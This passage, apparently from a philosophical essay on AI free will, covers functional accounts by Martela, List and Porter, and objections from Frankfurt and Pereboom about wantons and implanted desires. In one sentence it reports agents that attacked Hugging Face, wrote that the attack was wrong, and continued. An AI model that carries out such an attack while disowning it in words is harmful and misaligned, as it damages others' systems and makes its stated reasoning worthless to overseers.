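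List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, likewise treats free will as a question about which explanation of a system's behaviour works best. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, gives self-reflection a larger role. Porter found that language models responding to moral dilemmas could revise a choice when they encountered new information or an inconsistency, and concludes that systems capable of reasoning about themselves can have degrees of free will, even without consciousness.

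One objection is that functional free will may be too easy to have. People explain a chess program's moves by its goals and options, but few would say it has free will. Whether such an explanation is necessary also depends on the observer. A Minecraft player may have no other way to understand Voyager, but someone with the weights and the program could in principle calculate each move without mentioning goals. Martela and List can reply that the calculation would miss the pattern the goals explain, just as a list of every molecule's movements wouldn't explain why someone went to the shop.

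Another objection is that the three conditions leave out what Frankfurt considered essential, because a wanton could meet all of them. Voyager chooses goals, but that doesn't show that it has any attitude to its own motives. A reasoning model can write that it would rather not cheat, but that isn't enough either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was wrong and carried on. Their text alone doesn't show whether they were acting against their own will, like the addict, or whether what they wrote had no connection with what moved them.

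The objection most relevant to control concerns where an agent's aims come from. Suppose a neuroscientist secretly gives a man a desire and makes him wholeheartedly approve of it. The man then meets Frankfurt's conditions, yet many people would say the neuroscientist is in charge. Philosophers such as Derk Pereboom use cases like this against compatibilism in general. Developers do something similar when they train a model to have certain preferences and to endorse them.

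In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela describes AI as moving closer to adulthood because it increasingly has to make decisions about complex moral problems. He says that developers pass on their moral convictions to AI, and that they need to know enough moral philosophy to teach it to make the right choices in difficult situations. Developers could shape an AI's values and limit its access even if it chooses freely, just as parents can influence an adult's choice of career and an employer can withhold the combination to the office safe.
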